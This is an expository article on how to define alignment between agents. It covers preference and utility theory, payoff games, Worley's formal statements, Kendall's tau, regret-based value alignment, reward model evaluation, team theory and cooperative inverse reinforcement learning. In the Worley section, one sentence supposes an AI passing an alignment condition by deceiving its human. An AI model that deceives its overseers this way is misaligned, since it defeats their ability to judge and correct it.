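# Defining alignment between agents with identical, disjoint or partly overlapping preferences

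## Preferences, utilities and games

Alignment between two agents is the extent to which they want the same outcomes. An agent is anything that chooses among options based on what it wants, usually a person, but also a firm, a state or a computer program. The term "alignment" is most common in artificial intelligence (AI) research, where one agent is a machine and the other is the person it acts for. Economists had long studied the same problem between employers and employees, and game theorists had studied it between any two parties whose choices affect each other.

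In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) require a measure of alignment to rate two players as perfectly aligned if and only if their preferences are identical, and as perfectly misaligned if and only if their preferences are opposite. Most real pairs fall between these extremes, where the proposed definitions differ. The definitions all draw on the same few ideas from decision theory and game theory.

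### Preference orderings

A preference ordering is an agent's ranking of outcomes from worse to better, with ties allowed. It is built from the relation "at least as good as". An agent strictly prefers B to A if it considers B at least as good as A but does not consider A at least as good as B. If it considers each at least as good as the other, it is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions that make this relation a ranking. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two outcomes. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.

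The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Suppose an agent finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. If it starts with A, it should be willing to swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little money to swap C for A. It then has A again but less money, even though every trade accorded with its preferences.

Completeness is harder to defend. Someone may have no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty. If "preference" only means what an agent would choose when forced to, completeness holds automatically. But most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices, and many of them deny that rationality requires a judgment on every pair. This matters for alignment because an agent with no view on a pair of outcomes neither agrees nor disagrees with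 anyone else about it, yet the definitions in common use mostly assume complete preferences.

When the set of outcomes is finite, a complete and transitive ranking can always be represented by numbers, with higher numbers for better outcomes. These numbers are called ordinal utilities, and only their order matters, so 3, 2, 1, 0 and 1000, 7, 6, −2 describe the same ranking of four outcomes. Averaging them is therefore an error. For example, a coin flip between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, so it looks better than a coin flip between outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Renumbering the top outcome from 5 to 10 leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the second average to 5, which makes the second coin flip look better.

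### Utility functions over gambles

Decision theorists measure how strongly an agent prefers one thing to another by the risks it would take. Frank Ramsey proposed the method in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made it standard in 1944. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller choosing a holiday likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. She is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are varied until she is indifferent. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. This equals the expected utility of the lottery (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1).

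The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have to get 4, and the new function would be u′ = 4u + 1. Multiplying by a positive number a and adding a constant b is a positive affine transformation, and it doesn't change any of the agent's choices. A gamble with expected utility E on the old scale has expected utility aE + b on the new one, so the better of two gambles is still better. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. A negative a would reverse every comparison and describe an agent with exactly opposed preferences.

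Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices among gambles fit such a function if and only if its preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. The function is then unique up to positive affine transformation. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, never reverses the agent's preference between them.

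People violate independence in a well-known experiment by the economist Maurice Allais. Many of them prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each option, so making both choices violates independence, and no utility function over the sums of money can reproduce them. A definition of alignment that starts from a person's utility function therefore idealises the person to some degree.

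Utility here means numbers constructed to represent an agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this modern notion with an older one, in which utility was a quantity of pleasure. Because the numbers represent only each agent's own preferences, those of two agents share no common unit. Two travellers may rank the three cities alike and both be indifferent at odds of 3/4, even though one would be delighted to visit Cardiff and the other considers it the least bad of three dreary trips. Their choices among holidays and lotteries would not reveal this difference. Two agents can therefore have identical preferences even if one has more at stake than the other.

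The same fact rules out the simplest measure of alignment, subtracting one agent's utilities from the other's, because the difference would depend on which of many equally good scales we chose for each agent. Sourbut and colleagues therefore convert each utility function to a standard form before comparing them, and the choice of standard form affects the result.

### Payoff tables and the prisoner's dilemma

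A game has two or more players, each with a set of strategies and a utility function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' strategies. A two-player game can be written as a table in which one player picks the row and the other picks the column. Each cell lists the row player's utility first and the column player's second. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a prosecutor separates two accomplices and offers each leniency for confessing. A prisoner who stays silent is said to cooperate with the other prisoner, and one who confesses is said to defect.

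| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is Row's best response either way, and because the table is symmetric, it is also Column's.

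A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only one here. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no equilibrium in which each player settles on a single move. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many moves has an equilibrium if players may randomise among them.

Both players get 1 in the equilibrium and would get 3 if both cooperated. Moving from the first outcome to the second is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. If a coin decided which of them defected alone, each could expect 2.5, which is less than they would get by both cooperating.

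The argument doesn't depend on comparing Row's payoffs with Column's. Multiplying all of Column's payoffs by 100 leaves the dilemma unchanged, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) shows. The players also don't have to be selfish. The payoffs stand for whatever the players care about, so two charities with different causes can face the same dilemma. The bad result comes from how the two sets of preferences fit together. They are only partly opposed, since both players rank mutual cooperation above mutual defection. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times to see whether people would settle into the equilibrium. Flood and Dresher came to regard the game as evidence against treating equilibria as the natural solutions of games.

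### Common interest, conflict and mixed motives

Early game theory concentrated on games like chess, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. According to the Nobel Prize (2018) background paper on the 2005 economics award, the economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to the mixture of conflict and common interest in almost all decisions that involve several people. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) treated pure conflict as one limiting case and pure common interest, in which the players win or lose together, as the other. He called all other games bargaining or mixed-motive games.

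He illustrated the division with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who are on separate trains, cannot communicate, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. In the version with pure conflict, Moriarty wins a prize if they get off at the same station, and Holmes wins it if they do not. In the version with pure common interest, both win if they get off at the same station, whichever it is. In the last version, both win only if they get off at the same station, but Holmes wins more at one station and Moriarty wins more at the other.

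Schelling also illustrated this division with a graph, plotting each outcome as a point with one player's utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. All the points lie on a rising line in a game of pure common interest and on a falling line in a game of pure conflict. In a mixed-motive game, the line joining at least one pair of points rises and the line joining at least one other pair falls. The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game because the line from (1, 1) to (3, 3) rises and the line from (0, 5) to (5, 0) falls.

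Schelling adds in a footnote that the lines must be straight if the game is to be strictly pure. Suppose two players agree that r is better than q and q better than p, but the first values p, q and r at 0, 9 and 10 and the second at 0, 1 and 10. They must choose between q for certain and a coin flip between p and r. The coin flip is worth 5 to each, so the first player prefers q and the second prefers the coin flip, even though they rank the outcomes identically. Players with opposed rankings can also agree about a gamble. If the second player instead values p, q and r at 10, 9 and 0, the two disagree on every pair of outcomes, but both prefer q to the coin flip. Strictly identical preferences therefore agree on gambles as well as outcomes, and strictly opposed preferences disagree on both.

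The straight lines correspond to two standard kinds of game. In a common-payoff game, the players' utilities are equal in every outcome, and a positive affine transformation can turn any game whose points lie on a rising straight line into one. In a constant-sum game, the players' utilities add up to the same number in every outcome, and a game whose points lie on a falling straight line can be turned into one in the same way. For example, the outcomes (0, 30), (1, 20) and (3, 0) have different totals, but multiplying the first player's utilities by ten makes every total 30.

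The kind of game two parties are in also depends on all the actions available to them. If one partner in a common-interest game can threaten to wreck the joint effort unless the other pays, the outcome where the other pays is off the rising line, and the game becomes mixed.

"Disjoint" preferences have no single place in this scheme because the term can mean either opposed preferences, as in chess, or preferences about different features of the world. For example, one flatmate might care only about the temperature of the living room and the other only about what music is playing. They share no goal, but neither has any reason to frustrate the other, and a warm room with the right music playing fully satisfies both.

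### A human and five assistants

We will compare definitions of alignment using one small example. A human, H, has preferences over four outcomes, w, x, y and z. Any one of five assistants might act for H, and each has its own utility function over the same outcomes.

| | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Copy** | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| **Opposite** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
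| **Unrelated** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **Near** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Top-only** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The figures are utilities over gambles, so the spacing between them matters. Copy's numbers are H's multiplied by ten, and both agents are indifferent between x for certain and a gamble with a 2/3 chance of w and a 1/3 chance of z. Opposite's numbers are 3 minus H's, which reverses H's preferences. Yet at outcome w, H's raw figure differs from Copy's by 27 and from Opposite's by only 3.

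The other three assistants agree with H in part. Near swaps H's first and second choices and keeps the rest in order. Unrelated, like Near, would choose x if it acted alone, but its second choice is z, the outcome H likes least. Top-only shares H's favourite, w, but reverses H's order among the remaining three, so it chooses w when w is available and z when it is not.

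## Definitions that compare rankings

Some definitions of alignment use only the order in which each agent ranks the outcomes. They don't require a common unit for H's utilities and an assistant's, and some apply even to agents without a utility function.

### Worley's formal statements

Gordon Worley (2018), in *Prioritization Consequences of "Formally Stating the AI Alignment Problem"*, announced a formal statement of what it means to align an AI with human values. He starts from decision theory, with utility functions U_A and U_H over a set of choices X, where A is the AI and H is humanity treated as a single agent. Worley rejects the obvious requirement, that U_A equal U_H, because humanity's preferences may be too inconsistent for U_H to exist, and because A will probably have preferences about things humanity is indifferent to, such as which of two versions of its own code to run when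 both behave alike. Equality would also rule out Copy, whose utilities differ from H's only in scale.

He next considers requiring A to value every choice at least as much as H does. But adding 10 to each of Opposite's utilities, which changes none of its preferences, would let it pass, because 10, 11, 12 and 13 all exceed H's figures. He therefore settles on a condition about order:

**Statement 1.** A is aligned with H over X if, for all x and y in X, U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

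Statement 2 is the same condition for agents without utility functions. If H considers y at least as good as x, A must too. Worley wants this version because people often have inconsistent preferences and an AI with limited computing power can only approximate rationality. Both statements treat preferences as the target of alignment, an approach that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls "preferentist" and criticises.

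### Correcting the formula

Worley also explains in words that he wants Statement 1 to make A prefer one choice to another whenever H does, and to let A prefer either when H has no preference, but the formula guarantees neither.

Suppose H is indifferent between x and y. Then U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) and U_H(y) ≤ U_H(x), so the formula requires both U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y) and U_A(y) ≤ U_A(x), which means U_A(x) = U_A(y). A must therefore be indifferent wherever H is. For example, if H were indifferent between two equivalent versions of an AI's code, an AI that preferred to run one of them would count as misaligned.

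Suppose H strictly prefers y to x. The formula requires only U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y), which allows a tie. An assistant that assigns 0 to every outcome therefore satisfies Statement 1 whatever H prefers, although it has no reason to choose one outcome over another.

Strict inequalities fix both faults. In the corrected version, U_H(x) < U_H(y) implies U_A(x) < U_A(y). If H is indifferent, the condition requires nothing of A. If H prefers y, A must too, so the assistant with no preferences fails the condition. For agents with utility functions, the corrected version is equivalent to Statement 1 with A and H exchanged (whenever U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y), U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y)), so the implication in the original formula runs in the wrong direction.

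Swapping the agents in Statement 2 doesn't fix it, because preferences there may be incomplete. If H has no view on how two options compare, A couldn't have one either under the swapped condition. The strict version requires only that A strictly prefer y to x whenever H does, so A can still rank pairs on which H has no view.

The strict condition also appears in work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize numerical reward. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) start from pairs of recorded runs, called trajectories, where a person has judged one better than the other. They call a reward function human-aligned if the preferred trajectory earns the higher total reward in every pair. A reward function that gives 0 to everything is not human-aligned, because both trajectories in a pair earn the same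 total.

It is less clear whether A should have complete freedom where H is indifferent. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) examines this with reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers. The benchmark includes 102 questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model gets credit if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, as the strict condition requires. It gets more credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between its highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers. Otherwise, training could push a language model more strongly towards less varied answers than towards correct ones. In mid-2025, leading reward models scored between about 67 and 91 out of 100 on these questions. H may be indifferent between "red" and "green" as single answers and still dislike an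 assistant that always answers "red". In that case, H's preferences are about the pattern of answers, so single answers are the wrong choices to compare.

Worley came to doubt that A and H face the same set of choices, because each agent knows the choices and the other agent only through its own thoughts. His final version therefore requires A's preferences to follow A's model of H's preferences, and H's preferences to follow H's model of A's. It requires both because A could otherwise pass with a crude model of H or by deceiving H.

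### Kendall's tau

H has no ties, so an assistant satisfies the strict condition only if it ranks the four outcomes exactly as H does. Copy passes, and the other four assistants fail, whether they disagree with H about one pair of outcomes, as Near does, or about all six, as Opposite does.

A coefficient that the statistician Maurice Kendall developed in 1938, written τ (tau), gives a degree of agreement instead. A pair of outcomes is concordant if both agents rank it the same way round and discordant if they rank it opposite ways round. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n outcomes,

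τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

The denominator is the total number of pairs, which is six for four outcomes.

| | Ranking, best first | Concordant | Discordant | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy** | w, x, y, z | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| **Near** | x, w, y, z | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| **Unrelated** | x, z, w, y | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Top-only** | w, z, y, x | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Opposite** | z, y, x, w | 0 | 6 | −1 |

When neither agent has ties, τ equals twice the share of pairs on which they agree, minus one. A score of 0 means they agree on half the pairs, and six of the 24 possible rankings of four outcomes score 0 against H's. Top-only agrees with H only on the three pairs that include w, while Unrelated's three agreements follow no such pattern. Both score 0 because τ counts pairs regardless of where they stand in the ranking. An assistant that swapped y and z would likewise score 0.67, the same as Near, although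 it would pick H's favourite among the available outcomes whenever they included w or x.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a reward function fits a person's preferences with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a form of Kendall's tau. In the paper's example, a self-driving car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected reward of 4 (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50), so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer that the car stay parked. If so, the two rankings differ on one of the six pairs formed by the three outcomes and this policy, and the coefficient is 0.67.

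Without the gamble in the list, the two rankings would be the same and the coefficient would be 1. The reward function ranks the three certain outcomes correctly but treats a crash as too mild relative to a safe trip. A measure based on rankings can therefore detect some errors about strength of preference if the agents rank gambles as well as outcomes.

The coefficient uses a variant called tau-b, which adjusts for ties:

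τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_A)(C + D + T_H)).

T_A is the number of pairs on which only A is indifferent, and T_H is the number on which only H is. Suppose H became indifferent between y and z while Copy kept its ranking. Copy would agree with H on the five pairs that H still ranks, so T_H would be 1 and τ_b would be 5/√30, or about 0.91. Copy would still be fully aligned under the strict condition. Tau-b measures how similar two rankings are, so A scores lower for having a preference where H has none, although Worley wanted to allow such preferences. If an assistant is indifferent to everything and H has no ties, C, D and T_H are all 0, so τ_b is 0/0, which is undefined.

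Two small experiments suggest that the coefficient helps people choose reward functions. In the 2025 study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for an agent in a simple grid world. They picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The "expert" preferences behind the coefficient came from the task's own performance measure, so this study didn't test the method on a real person's judgments.

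The 2026 study did this using an expert's choices between video clips of a simulated moon lander. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward function, and six of them saw the coefficient as they worked. Agents trained on those six people's reward functions landed on the target pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were small and results varied widely within them.

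### Agreement on the best option

An assistant that acts for H needs to choose well, and it may not matter how it ranks the options it would never choose. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, define alignment by how much the human loses when a robot acts. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state of an environment. Let V\*(s) be the expected total reward, by the human's reward function, of acting as well as possible from state s, and let V_A(s) be the expected total reward, by the same function, of following the robot's policy. The policy is ε-value aligned in that environment if

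V\*(s) − V_A(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

The difference is the human's regret, and alignment is exact when ε is 0. The robot's utilities don't appear in the formula and matter only because they affect what the robot does.

Applied to the five assistants, with one choice per state, the definition gives H these losses:

| Outcomes available | Copy | Near | Unrelated | Top-only | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
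| **w, x, y, z** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **x, y, z** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When w is available, Top-only is exactly aligned and Near isn't, even though Near has a much higher τ. Without w, Top-only picks z and does as badly as Opposite. Unrelated matches Near in both rows because both choose x, but if only w and z were left, Unrelated would pick z and H would lose 3.

The result therefore depends on which states the environment contains. In an environment that includes both rows of the table, Top-only is ε-value aligned only if ε is at least 2. Suppose that for every pair of outcomes, some state offers only those two. Then a rational assistant is guaranteed to choose well in every state only if it shares all of H's strict preferences, so exact alignment in such an environment amounts to the corrected version of Statement 1.

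Brown and colleagues' definition also excludes the indifferent agent. They count a rational robot as exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward function is also optimal under the human's. A robot that gets zero reward for everything is not aligned, because every policy is optimal for it, including those that are worst for the human. An aligned robot may still favour one of several policies that are optimal for the human, because the definition doesn't require all of them to be optimal for the robot.

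The aim is a short "driver's test" that a person could give to any robot. In one example, a robot crosses a grid where the human's reward is 50 for the goal square, −1 for a white square and −50 for a blue one. Two questions are enough to verify exact alignment: whether the robot prefers reaching the goal to visiting more white squares, and whether it prefers white squares to blue. The proof assumes that the robot is rational and that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features. Watching the robot act can't establish exact alignment, because the robot might act differently the next time it reaches the same state.

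A robot could still pass in one environment and fail in another, as Top-only does when w disappears. Brown and colleagues prove that testing a robot in two environments can be enough to determine whether it is ε-value aligned in all environments with the same states and the same human reward function. The tester must be able to construct those two environments and learn the robot's entire optimal policy in each.

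Muslimani and colleagues object to defining alignment by optimal policies. An agent that learns while it works follows a suboptimal policy much of the time, so its actions depend partly on how its reward function ranks mediocre behaviour. The trajectory coefficient can differ between two reward functions that share an optimal policy but rank other behaviour differently.

### Rankings and choices in reward models

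Developers of language models use both kinds of test. They train reward models on human comparisons of answers and use the models' scores to train a language model or to pick the best of several answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as its agreement with the true reward in ranking pairs of answers. Without ties, this is the share of concordant pairs, so it carries the same information as τ. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of cases in which the reward model ranks the best of N answers first.

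*RMGAP* (2026) describes best-of-N accuracy as the stricter test because a single ranking error fails a case. That holds when each pair compares the preferred answer with a rejected one, as in *RMGAP*. If the pairs also include comparisons among the rejected answers, doing well on one test doesn't imply doing well on the other. For example, Top-only passes the best-of-four test with half its pairs wrong, and Near fails it with five of its six pairs right.

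Real models can also score similarly on one of the two measures and differ more on the other. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports results for two models on 495 sets of four responses from a video benchmark. R1-Reward ranked 68.4% of pairs correctly and MM-RLHF-Reward 67.0%, but R1-Reward put the best response first in 44.8% of the sets and MM-RLHF-Reward in 36.6%.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether pairwise accuracy predicts how well a language model performs once it is optimised for a reward model's scores. They made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the training comparisons, and used each in turn as the true preferences. The rank correlation between accuracy and performance was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several answers and 0.61 when it guided reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy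 still led to quite different performance. Under reinforcement learning, accuracy predicted performance better when the test pairs compared top-ranked answers with mid-ranked ones, which suggests that errors near the top of the ranking matter more in that setting.

A ranking also doesn't measure how much is lost through an error. If H's utility for w rose from 3 to 1,000, H's ranking would stay the same and Near's τ would still be 0.67, but H's loss when Near chose x would rise from 1 to 998. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. It measures error by how often a learned reward and the true reward rank two typical answers differently, counting half a difference when only one of the rewards ties the answers. If rewards have no upper limit, this error can be arbitrarily close to zero while the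 loss in expected true reward is arbitrarily large.

Sriraman and Block nevertheless prefer the ranking error to one based on the size of rewards. They doubt that a true numerical reward exists beyond the order of the answers, because people usually supply only comparisons between them. They judge a method by its win rate, which is how often its answer beats one from the original language model. By that standard, a small ranking error guarantees good results if the method chooses from a suitable number of candidates and the original model produces good answers often enough. The guarantee would not reassure H in the example with 1,000, because H's choices among gambles would show that losing w is far worse than any other mistake. Measures built on utility functions reflect that difference.

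## When preferences are identical

Copy ranks every outcome and every gamble as H does, so it has no reason to choose anything that H would reject. Identical preferences remove conflict between two agents, but the agents can still do badly together if neither can predict what the other will do, or if one has information that the other lacks.

### Two senses of wanting the same thing

Two people can have the same desire and still be in conflict. In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant repeats a remark attributed to Francis I of France about his rival, the Emperor Charles V: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also." Both wanted Milan. Kant used the remark against people who treated the desire for happiness as a universal law of conduct because everyone has it. He replied that each person wants his own happiness, so the shared desire has a different object in each case, and these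 objects may happen to be compatible but need not be.

The conflict becomes visible once the description of each outcome includes who gets what.

| | Charles holds Milan | Francis holds Milan |
|---|---|---|
| **Charles** | 1 | 0 |
| **Francis** | 0 | 1 |

Each ruler could express his desire as "I hold Milan", but the sentence describes a different state of the world depending on who says it. A preference that refers in this way to the person who has it is self-regarding. The utilities in each column add up to 1, so two rulers with the same self-regarding desire are playing a constant-sum game. If both ranked a third outcome last, such as a war that destroyed the city, the game would have mixed motives.

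Agents can also have different desires about themselves but prefer the same state of the world. A lecturer wants to speak and a student wants to listen, yet both prefer a world in which the lecture takes place. Agents have identical preferences if and only if they rank states of the world in the same way, so the lecturer and the student have identical preferences about the lecture, while the two rulers do not have identical preferences.

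A designer can make the same mistake by copying a person's desires into a machine. A robot that watches someone every morning could learn that people want coffee. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the robot should want the person to have coffee, not want coffee for itself. Otherwise, when only one cup is left, the robot and the person will be rivals, like Francis and Charles.

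### Common payoffs and the theory of teams

Any game between two agents with identical preferences is a common-payoff game once we put their utilities on the same scale. If the players choose the combination of strategies with the highest shared payoff, neither can gain by switching, because no outcome has a higher payoff. The best outcome for the group is therefore always a Nash equilibrium, unlike mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

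Economists call a group whose members have identical preferences a team. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, studied teams as a particularly simple form of organisation and a first step towards understanding organisations in general. In a 1972 book, he and Roy Radner defined a team as an organisation whose members have only common interests (quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams*, 2006). In a later dictionary entry, Radner (2018) adds that the members share the same beliefs, but control different decisions and may base them on different information. Team theory deals with who should make which decisions, who should have which information, and what rules the members should follow as a result. According to the economist Groves, the standard team problem contains no incentive problem, because the members have no conflict of interest.

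A small example shows the kind of problem that remains. Two sales agents work for the same firm and care only about its profit. Each receives one order, worth 10 or 4 with equal probability, and must accept or refuse it without knowing what the other has received. Filling one order costs 2, but filling two costs 10 in total because the factory has to pay overtime.

The agents do best by accepting only orders worth 10. The firm then earns 10 when both orders are worth 10, 8 when only one is, and nothing when neither is, for an average of 6.5. If the agents could compare orders first, they would fill one of them when both were worth 4 and earn 2 instead of nothing, which would raise the average to 7. A phone call is therefore worth up to 0.5 to the firm, even though both agents want the same thing.

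### Coordination failure

Better information doesn't always help. In the following game, both players know all the payoffs and have to choose at the same time.

| | Column chooses A | Column chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses A** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Row chooses B** | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

Both players choosing A is the best outcome and an equilibrium. Both choosing B is also an equilibrium, because if Column chooses B, Row gets 5 by choosing B and 0 by switching to A, and Column faces the same payoffs if Row chooses B. Both would prefer the 10 they would get if both chose A, but neither can get it by switching alone.

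Row's best choice depends on how likely Column is to choose A. If that probability is p, A is worth 10p to Row and B is worth 5(1 − p), so A is better only if p is more than 1/3. So if both players have settled on B, or each suspects that the other has, they can keep choosing it indefinitely. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses A with probability 1/3. They then often fail to match and can expect only about 3.3 each, less than the 5 they would each get by settling on B.

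Malikopoulos (2025) explains in *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* that team theorists call an equilibrium in a team problem "person-by-person optimal". Every team-optimal solution meets this condition, but a solution that meets it may not be team-optimal.

The difference can also arise without two separate options like A and B. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) notes that checking one member at a time can fail even when the team's payoff is concave, and so has no separate peaks, if it is made of flat pieces. For example, suppose two partners work x and y hours, and their shared payoff is 3 × min(x, y) − x − y. If both work 4 hours, the payoff is 4. It falls to 3 if one works an extra hour and to 2 if one works an hour less. But if both worked 8 hours, it would be 8.

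Players who can talk beforehand can agree on A, and neither has any reason to break the agreement. Without such an agreement, standard game theory gives them little help. Row should choose A if Column will, and Column should choose A if Row will, but this reasoning gives neither a reason to expect the other to choose A. Colman and Gold (2017), in *Team reasoning*, conclude that standard game theory cannot explain why people choose the outcome that is best for all players, although nearly everyone who faces this kind of choice does so.

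The economist Bacharach proposed that people sometimes reason as members of a team. Each works out which combination of actions best achieves the group's goal, and then does their part. Row and Column have the same goal, so team reasoning changes only the question they ask, from "What should I do, given what the other will do?" to "What should we do?" It leads them both to choose A in this game. It would not favor either option if both had a payoff of 10, which is the difficulty in the common-interest version of Schelling's train example. Coordination also matters when several principals each have their own agent. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the principals can do very badly even if every agent shares its principal's preferences.

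### Learning a reward that only the human knows

An AI system usually has to start work without knowing exactly what the person it serves wants. One way to find out is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour, assumes it is optimal, and infers the reward function that would explain it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with this. A robot that adopts a person's reward function as its own might want coffee for itself instead of wanting the person to have it. The assumption of optimal behaviour is also a problem, because making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it to make coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot would ask questions and try things out.

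They therefore model the problem as a game that they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. It proceeds as follows:

1. Chance selects a starting state and a number or set of numbers, θ, that determines the reward function. The human sees θ. The robot knows only how likely each value is.
2. The human and the robot each choose an action, and each sees what the other did.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The robot's payoff is the human's actual reward.
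4. The robot updates its beliefs about θ from what the human did, the state changes, and the next round begins.

An optimal pair of policies maximises the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember anything else about the past. The human's teaching and the robot's learning need no separate rewards, because both raise their shared payoff.

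In the main example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

A human who ignored the robot would make two of whichever item she valued more, and would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Suppose the robot expects this and sees her make two staples. It infers that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each item are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples.

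Suppose θ is 0.49. If the human makes two staples, she earns 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples earn 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, she earns only 1, but the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

For any θ below 0.5, making one of each yields a total of 51, and making two staples yields 92(1 − θ). The human should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.55). The robot's responses remain optimal when she follows this rule, so the two policies form an equilibrium. An expert demonstration is not the human's best response to a robot that expects one, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert demonstrations.

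The example also shows that agents with identical preferences can rank actions differently. When θ is 0.49 and the robot has seen two staples, it thinks 90 staples are better than 50 of each, while the human knows they are worse. Kendall's τ between their rankings of the robot's three options is 0.33. Someone who measures alignment by comparing rankings of actions can therefore mistake a difference in information for a difference in preferences.

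In the experiments, a program played the human and steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the available time. The robot used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much reward each part of the grid offered, then started at a random point and had to collect reward itself. During the demonstration, the program either collected as much reward as it could or gave up some to teach the robot more about the grid's rewards. In one example, the reward-maximising demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the instructive one visited both areas of high reward.

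Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both kinds of demonstration on 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features. The instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and more accurate estimates of the reward (p < 0.0001 on every measure). Regret was lowest when the robot expected the human to be moderately good at maximising reward. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstration, and if it expected perfect behaviour, many different reward functions would have produced the same path. The teachers were simulated, so these results don't establish how well real people would teach.

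Optimal policies for CIRL were hard to compute except for small problems. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the human has full information to make the calculation exponentially easier. They also relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the human still taught the robot, and the robot obtained more reward for her by interpreting her actions as teaching.

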